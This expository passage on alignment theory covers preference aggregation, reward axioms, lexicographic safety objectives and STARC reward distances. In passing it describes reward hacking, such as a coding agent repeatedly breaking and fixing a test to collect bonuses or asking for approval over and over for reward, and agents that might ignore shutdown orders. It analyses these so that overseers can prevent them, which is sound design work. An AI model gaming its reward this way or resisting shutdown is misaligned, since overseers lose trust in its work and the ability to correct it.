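(win rate of x over y) − ½ ≤ β(L × average utility of x − ℓ × average utility of y).

Answers from Nash learning win at least half the time against answers from any other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. The left-hand side is then at least zero, so the best policy's average utility is at most L/ℓ times that of Nash learning. Computing L/ℓ gives the formula above.

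This guarantee still holds when the model must stay close to its starting point, but the Bradley–Terry guarantee does not. The distortion of Bradley–Terry can then grow exponentially with β. This can happen when most comparisons involve an answer that the original model almost never gives, because the fit then describes that answer well but ranks the answers the model does give in the wrong order. If the choice of one answer in a pair depends on the other, the distortion can be unbounded even for a fixed β.

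A high average can also hide a badly served group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, note that the guarantee for Nash learning covers the whole population but not groups within it. Their method lets the answer depend on which groups a user belongs to, and gives the same guarantee to every group on a list chosen in advance, even if the groups overlap. In a test that simulated one comparison per person from human ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The method cannot help when everyone must receive the same answer, as with a rule about which requests to refuse.

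Another remedy is to collect more information from each judge. Halpern and colleagues explain that an overseer with only one comparison per judge cannot tell an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. They report that two comparisons per judge can be enough to recover the mix of preferences, under some assumptions about its structure. An overseer could also ask some judges how much harm each answer would do, and check whether the reward ranks the most harmful answers low enough.

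### When the majority should not decide

Majority consistency requires an answer to come first if most judges rank it first. Maura-Rivero and colleagues criticize Bradley–Terry for violating this axiom. In their example, three of five judges rank the answers B, A, C and two rank them A, C, B. A has seven pairwise wins and B has six, so Bradley–Terry gives A the higher reward although most judges rank B first. A maximal lottery would always choose B.

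Now suppose the options are answers to a medical question, and the two judges who put B last are toxicologists who noticed that it recommends a lethal dose. Majority consistency would require choosing B. The Bradley–Terry reward avoids B only because C is in the pool, since without C, B beats A by three votes to two. An overseer who trusts the toxicologists more should not rely on C happening to be there. Counting each toxicologist's vote twice gives A a majority of four to three, and giving them a veto would protect against a larger number of mistaken judges.

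The minority may instead be the people an answer would harm. In the example with β = 5, the 20% have far more at stake than everyone else. Bachmann and colleagues question whether a system should treat all stakeholders equally when it affects some more than others. Unequal weights can address this, but someone has to decide who gets more weight, preferably before seeing which answer would win.

Unanimity is harder to reject, but a reward can satisfy it and still be inaccurate. If every judge prefers a flattering answer to a correct one, unanimity requires the reward to score the flattering answer higher. An overseer should therefore include questions with known answers to detect mistakes that the judges share.

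Random answers cause a different problem. Suppose a maximal lottery gives each of three answers a third of the time, and one of them explains how to make a poison. Someone who asks five times has an 87% chance of getting the instructions at least once. The overseer can prevent this by computing the lottery only over answers that pass a fixed safety test.

Randomness may be unacceptable even when the remaining answers are all safe, because two people who ask whether they qualify for the same benefit should not get different answers by chance. Drawing one answer at random and giving it to everyone would make the system consistent, but the judges who preferred another answer would never see it used.

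## Setting a reward for tasks of many steps

The rewards in earlier sections grade one answer at a time. An agent that repairs software or manages an inbox takes many steps, and the overseer cares about the whole sequence, or history. Developers usually write a Markov reward, which gives each step a number that depends only on the current state and action, and train the agent to maximize the expected total. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton conjectured that every goal can be expressed this way, which is known as the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions under which it holds.

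Markov rewards reduce the computation needed for planning. If the reward for a step doesn't depend on the past, neither does the best next action, so a program can find good plans one step at a time instead of comparing every possible history. Most ways of expressing richer goals lose some of this advantage.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Actions have uncertain results, so the overseer has to compare lotteries, which give each possible history a probability. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that leads to A with probability p and to C otherwise. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed four axioms:

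- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the overseer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some p makes the overseer indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.

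They proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when we can give each history a number, its utility, such that the overseer always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The numbers are unique except for the choice of unit and zero point.

We can use continuity to find these utilities. Suppose an agent might repair a database, leave it alone or destroy it. We give repair a utility of 1 and destruction a utility of 0, then decide how likely repair must be, if the only other outcome is destruction, for an attempt to be as good as leaving the database alone. If the answer is 99.9%, leaving it alone has a utility of 0.999, and the agent should attempt the repair only if the risk of destruction is below 0.1%.

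*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) calls the third axiom "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but this axiom concerns a branch that two lotteries share, while Luce's and Arrow's axioms concern other options on a menu or in a ranking.

### From whole histories to single steps

The theorem assigns a number to each history, not to each step. We could define a step's reward as the change in utility it causes, but this change may depend on everything that happened before. With 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ histories to score.

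Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, add an axiom called memorylessness: putting the same earlier steps in front of two futures never changes which future is better. Write t·h for the history that starts with step t and continues with h. Preferences between futures are then the same after t as before it, and utilities are unique apart from their unit and zero point, so

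u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) > 0.

Here r(t) is the reward for the step and m(t) is a reward multiplier, which scales all later rewards. The overseer needs two numbers for each step instead of one for each history.

The fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues, temporal indifference, limits the multiplier to a discount between 0 and 1. It requires each step t to have a number γ in that range such that, for all lotteries A and B, the overseer is indifferent between

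- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B otherwise
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A otherwise.

If we set the two expected utilities equal and multiply by 1 + γ, we get u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ[u(A) − u(B)]. Putting t first therefore shrinks every difference in utility between futures by the same factor, γ. If B is the empty history, with utility 0, then u(t·A) = r(t) + γu(A), where r(t) is the utility of t alone. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold exactly when a Markov reward with such discounts represents the preferences, and they give a version of the theorem in the proof language Lean. The discount may differ between steps, although developers usually use the same one throughout.

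Additivity, a stronger axiom from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, sets every multiplier to 1, so utility is a plain sum of rewards. Under this axiom, we can make the same change to the earlier steps in one branch of each of two lotteries without affecting which lottery is better, even if their other branches differ. For any future h with nonzero utility, an even chance of h or nothing is the same lottery as an even chance of nothing or h. If we put t in front of the first branch of each, then by additivity an even chance of t·h or nothing is as good as an even chance of t or h. This gives r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h), so m(t) = 1.

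Without the multiplier, one step cannot change how much later steps matter. Suppose an agent practises on a copy of a database and then connects to the live one, and the state does not record which one it is using. A faulty command carries a penalty of 1 on the copy and 100 on the live system, and the rewards for useful commands are also 100 times larger on the live system. A multiplier of 100 on the "connect" step produces this difference. A plain sum penalises a fault equally in both places, and a discount, which cannot exceed 1, cannot increase the penalty for later faults.

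### Order in time and equal treatment

Suppose the overseer wants an agent to ask before it deletes files, and the state records neither approval nor deletion. "Ask, then delete" and "delete, then ask" earn the same undiscounted total, r(ask) + r(delete). Discounting can give them different totals, but it does not express the rule. If deleting is better than stopping once the agent has approval, r(delete) must be positive, so deleting is also better than stopping when the agent never asked. Memorylessness already excludes the rule, because approval changes which future is better.

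If the state shows whether the files still exist, the overseer can give the reward for asking permission only while they do. This favours asking before deleting, but deletion still earns the same after a refusal as after an approval, and the agent may ask repeatedly to collect more reward.

The usual fix is to record approval in the state. Deletion can then earn 1 with approval and lose 10 without it. But each yes/no fact doubles the number of states, so recording 20 separate approvals multiplies it by about a million, and the overseer has to know in advance which facts will matter. A reward machine is a more compact alternative that keeps a short list of memory states, such as "approved" and "not approved", and uses a different reward in each. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proposes axioms for preferences that depend on the past. One of them,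 dynamic consistency, requires that if two plans start the same way and the first is at least as good as the second whatever happens next, then the first is at least as good now.

Markov rewards also cannot express some demands for equal treatment. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, recount a 2021 theorem that every finite environment has some division of policies into good and bad ones that no Markov reward matches. (A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions.) For example, suppose an assistant handles two identical claims in turn, and the overseer accepts only paying both or refusing both. The rewards are a for paying the first claim, b for refusing it, c for paying the second and d for refusing it. The acceptable policies earn a + c and b + d, and the unacceptable ones earn a + d and b + c. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so the two acceptable policies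 cannot both earn more than the two unacceptable ones. Recording the first decision in the state solves this too.

A reward based on what happens cannot reflect what an agent would do in situations that never arise. Two agents might differ only in whether they would obey an order to shut down. If nobody gives the order, they produce the same histories and earn the same reward. Bowling and colleagues exclude any preference between such agents through an assumption about what a goal is, before any axiom applies. An overseer who cares about the difference has to create the situation in a test.

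### Prohibitions and limits on risk

The continuity axiom rules out absolute prohibitions. Suppose the reward is −1,000,000 for destroying the backups and 1 for taking some shortcut. The shortcut is then worth taking whenever its chance of destroying the backups is less than one in a million. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero. Small risks also add up. An agent that takes a million shortcuts, each with a one in two million chance of destroying the backups, has an expected total reward of 500,000 and a 39% chance of destroying them at least once.

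Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study a literal version of the prohibition. Their axiom, Safety First, ranks any safe lottery above any lottery with a positive chance of the disaster, however small. This contradicts continuity, which requires some mix of a good safe result and the disaster to be exactly as good as a mediocre safe result. Under Safety First, no such mix exists, because any chance of disaster makes the mix worse than the mediocre result, and with no chance of disaster it is better.

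Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences without continuity still have utilities, but each utility is a list of numbers. We compare two lists by their first numbers and look at the next only if those are equal. If there is only one kind of disaster, and preferences among safe outcomes are continuous, the list needs only two numbers. The agent first maximises the chance of avoiding the disaster, then uses expected reward to break ties. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with suitable discounting, such an agent has a best policy that uses no memory or randomness and works from every starting state.

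The drawback is that no reward can justify even a tiny rise in risk. If doing the job carries a risk one in a trillion higher than doing nothing, the agent does nothing. Estimates of risk also rarely tie exactly, so expected reward will almost never matter. One earlier algorithm allows some slack, but slack can cause cycles if we apply it to pairs of plans. Suppose we ignore differences in risk below 0.1 percentage points:

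| Plan | Risk of disaster | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 1 |
| B | 0.06% | 2 |
| C | 0.12% | 3 |

B beats A on reward, C beats B on reward, and A beats C on safety. The overseer has regained some flexibility by giving up transitivity.

Shakerinava and colleagues call these lists lexicographic rewards, and accept that they suit only goals that the overseer refuses to trade off, which may be uncommon. In a known, fixed environment, a single number may be enough. For example, if every other plan is riskier than the safest one by at least one in 1,000, and total rewards never differ by more than 1, any penalty above 1,000 makes the safest plan score highest.

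The overseer could instead set a constraint, asking for as much useful work as possible while keeping the average chance of harm at or below 1%. Suppose plan A does 1 unit of work with no risk, plan B does 5 units with a 2% risk, and idling does no work and carries no risk. A is better than B, because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose the agent flips a coin and runs the plan only on heads, idling on tails. With A it does 0.5 units on average, and with B it does 2.5 units with a 1% risk, so B is now better. Adding the same chance of idling to both plans has reversed the preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints can also violate continuity.

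In this example, the best plan is to toss a coin between A and B, which does 3 units of work at an average risk of 1% but exposes half the users to a 2% risk. Constrained problems often require randomising like this, and the best policy can depend on where the agent starts. A limit of zero rules out both the coin toss and plan B. It leads to the same choice as lexicographic rewards if some plan is completely safe, but gives the agent no guidance if none is.

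### Fair chances and attitudes to risk

Suppose two equally ill patients, Ann and Bob, need the last hospital bed, and the overseer is indifferent about which of them gets it. Independence implies that a coin toss between them is as good as giving the bed to Bob outright. Many people would consider the toss better because it is fairer.

The overseer can keep independence by treating the draw as part of what happened. "Bob got the bed after a fair draw" is then a different history from "Bob got the bed" and can have a higher utility. This works only if the history records the draw. If the agent randomises internally, the history records only who got the bed.

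Whether independence should cover an agent's own randomising also matters for entropy bonuses, which trainers add to the reward to encourage a policy to spread its probability over several actions. These bonuses violate independence if the axiom covers the agent's own choices. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies its axioms only to chance in the environment, and entropy bonuses then follow from them.

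Abel and colleagues note that independence also excludes some attitudes to risk, citing an example by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain 1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. In each choice, the two options share an 89% chance of the same outcome, which is 1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under independence, this shared part cannot affect which option a person prefers, so anyone with both preferences violates independence.

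Other attitudes to risk require memory. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, chance first gives the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses 0 or 1. If the overseer penalises variation in the total heavily enough, the best plan is to choose the opposite of the first number, so that the total is always 1. The agent can do this only if it remembers the first number. An ordinary reward can produce this behaviour once the state records that number.

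### Refusing to compare, and cycles

Completeness rules out the instruction "do not weigh these against each other". An overseer might refuse to say how much patient privacy a faster cure is worth, which is different from being indifferent. Someone indifferent between releasing the records and delaying the research would choose the delay if it became a day shorter, but someone who refuses to compare the two would not.

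One repair is to keep a separate reward for each value and let the agent act only when an option is better on all of them, as in the ordering by unanimous improvement. The agent refers every other decision to a person. With many values, it has to refer most decisions, and waiting for an answer delays the research anyway. The overseer therefore still needs to choose a default and defend it.

Transitivity rules out following the majority when its verdicts form a cycle. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) replaces the reward with a margin for each pair of situations and actions, and these margins can form cycles. A policy then has no score of its own, and we can judge it only against other policies.

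### What each formalism can express

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of writing down an objective. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they proved whether the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can. They considered only policies that choose each action from the current state alone. The table covers six of the formalisms:

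| Formalism | Example of what it can express | Example of what it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward with a constant discount | Graded results, with early ones counting more | A ranking in which a tiny change of policy causes a jump in value |
| Reward machine | Everything a Markov reward can, plus rewards that depend on remembered events | The same kind of jump |
| Linear temporal logic, which marks each history true or false | "Never delete before approval" | A strict ranking of three fixed plans with certain results |
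| Long-run average reward | Steady performance over an endless task | A difference confined to the early steps |
| Function of the expected total | "At least a 50% chance of success, with no credit for more" | Some rules that need memory |
| Any function that scores whole histories | Everything in the first four rows | The 50% threshold |

The jump matters for prohibitions. Suppose one agent never deletes the archive, and another has a one in a million chance of deleting it at each step of an endless task. The second will almost certainly delete it eventually, so the temporal rule "never delete" scores the first agent 1 and the second 0. A Markov reward with a discount of 0.99 lowers the second agent's score by only a ten-thousandth of the penalty. The long-run average has the opposite weakness, since a single disaster in the first week doesn't affect it if normal work then resumes.

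No practical formalism is best for everything, because reward machines, temporal logic, average rewards, functions of the expected total and rewards with a bonus for randomising can each express a ranking that the other four cannot. Other formalisms can express far more, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise them in general. One of these formalisms needs a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, so a task with 1,000 states and 10 actions would need 10 million functions.

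### A bad objective or a bad axiom

Abel and colleagues object to treating reward as the universal language for goals, because anyone who writes a Markov reward forces the goal to satisfy all five axioms, often without noticing. They would keep using rewards but want researchers to explore other ways to express goals too. Subramani and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that if preferences ought to satisfy independence and continuity, there may be little to gain from formalisms more expressive than functions that score whole histories.

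The violations described above have more than one cause. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend independence by imagining that someone has tossed the coin but not yet revealed the result. If it landed on the shared branch, the choice makes no difference, and otherwise the overseer would want the better option. The 1% limit on average harm does badly by this standard, because once the coin has selected plan B, the user faces a 2% risk of harm, which the overseer would have refused. The overseer probably wanted a limit for each user, in which case the objective was wrong.

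The same argument seems to count against the draw for the hospital bed. If the coin selects Bob, an overseer who prefers a draw to simply choosing Bob should toss again, and keep tossing. But the overseer can reply that Bob has now won a fair draw, so giving him the bed is fair. The objective and the axiom are both sound, but the description of the outcome was incomplete because it left out the draw. The rules about approval and equal treatment fail similarly, because the state leaves out something that matters.

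Continuity is harder to judge. People accept tiny risks of death whenever they drive, and an agent that gave safety absolute priority could do almost nothing. But many rules that start with "never" concern actions, not probabilities. If an agent must never run a certain command, the overseer can remove the command without changing the reward. Harms that can follow from permitted actions still need either a finite penalty or strict priority. Completeness is the least convincing of the four as a requirement of reason, since someone who doesn't know how to compare privacy with a cure has made no mistake.

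An overseer can catch many of these problems before training by writing short histories that test each instruction and adding up the rewards in each history. For the rule about approval, "ask, get approval, delete" should earn more than "ask, get approval, stop", and "stop" should earn more than "delete". The overseer should also divide the gain from a typical shortcut by the penalty for the worst outcome. This gives the largest risk of that outcome that the agent will accept for that gain, which the overseer may find too high.

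### Comparing two reward functions

Overseers may have two candidate rewards, perhaps one that an engineer wrote and one learned from judges' comparisons. The numbers can look very different even if both rewards rank every policy the same way. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified the most important case in 1999. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and add

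γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount. Over an endless task, each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Only −Φ(starting state) remains, which is the same for every policy, so the ranking stays the same in every environment.

This makes it safe to reward progress, as long as setbacks lose as much reward as progress earns. Suppose a coding agent earns a bonus whenever a failing test starts to pass. It can keep collecting the bonus by breaking and repairing the same test. If Φ is the number of passing tests, the agent loses as much reward by breaking a test as it earns by repairing it, so it gains nothing by repeating the cycle. Abel and Ho make the same point about a runner who rewards herself for beating yesterday's time. Unless she also penalizes herself for getting slower, her best plan is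 to slow down and speed up repeatedly.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses a complete version of this result. In a given environment, two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if we can turn one into the other by adding potentials, multiplying by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. The last change is safe only while the environment stays the same. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal chance. Rewards of 0 for X and 2 for Y are then equivalent to rewards of 1 for each. If X becomes 90% likely in deployment, the averages become 0.2 and 1, and the two rewards may favour different policies.

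A distance between rewards should ignore these harmless changes. STARC distances do so by replacing each reward with a standard representative of all its equivalents, rescaling it to a fixed size, and only then measuring the difference. The simplest case is an agent that makes the same choice over and over in a single state. We can then standardise a reward by subtracting its average over the actions, as the Matthews coefficient does with labels:

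| Reward | Ask a human | Act alone | Do nothing | Raw distance from first | STARC distance from first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 30 | 20 | 10 | 35.3 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The second reward ranks the actions identically to the first, yet it is by far the furthest from it by raw distance. The fourth reverses the ranking and has the largest possible STARC distance from the first. An agent trained on the third acts alone, which scores halfway between the best and worst actions under the first reward.

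Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance limits this kind of loss. Suppose training on reward R₂ moves an agent from one policy to another that R₂ ranks at least as high. Measured by R₁, the loss is at most

U × d(R₁, R₂) × (best expected total under R₁ − worst),

where d is the distance and the constant U does not depend on the two rewards. There is also a lower limit of the same form, with a smaller constant, which some pair of policies always reaches. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss.

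Any two distances with both guarantees are equivalent up to constants, meaning one is always between two fixed positive multiples of the other. This is weaker than the uniqueness in Selten's theorem. If those multiples are far apart, two valid distances can rank two candidates differently by closeness to the intended reward.

The choice of distance made some difference in experiments. Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments and measured how much an agent loses by optimising the wrong one. The correlation between distance and loss was 0.856 for one STARC distance and 0.873 for another. It was 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier distance that ignores how the environment responds to actions and has neither guarantee.

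Estimates of the distance between two rewards can be much too high when they come from samples. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a copy that differed only by added potentials. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite, so the order was right but the values were not. An overseer can make such a copy and estimate its distance first. If a candidate's estimate is no higher than the copy's, the samples do not show that the candidate differs from the original.
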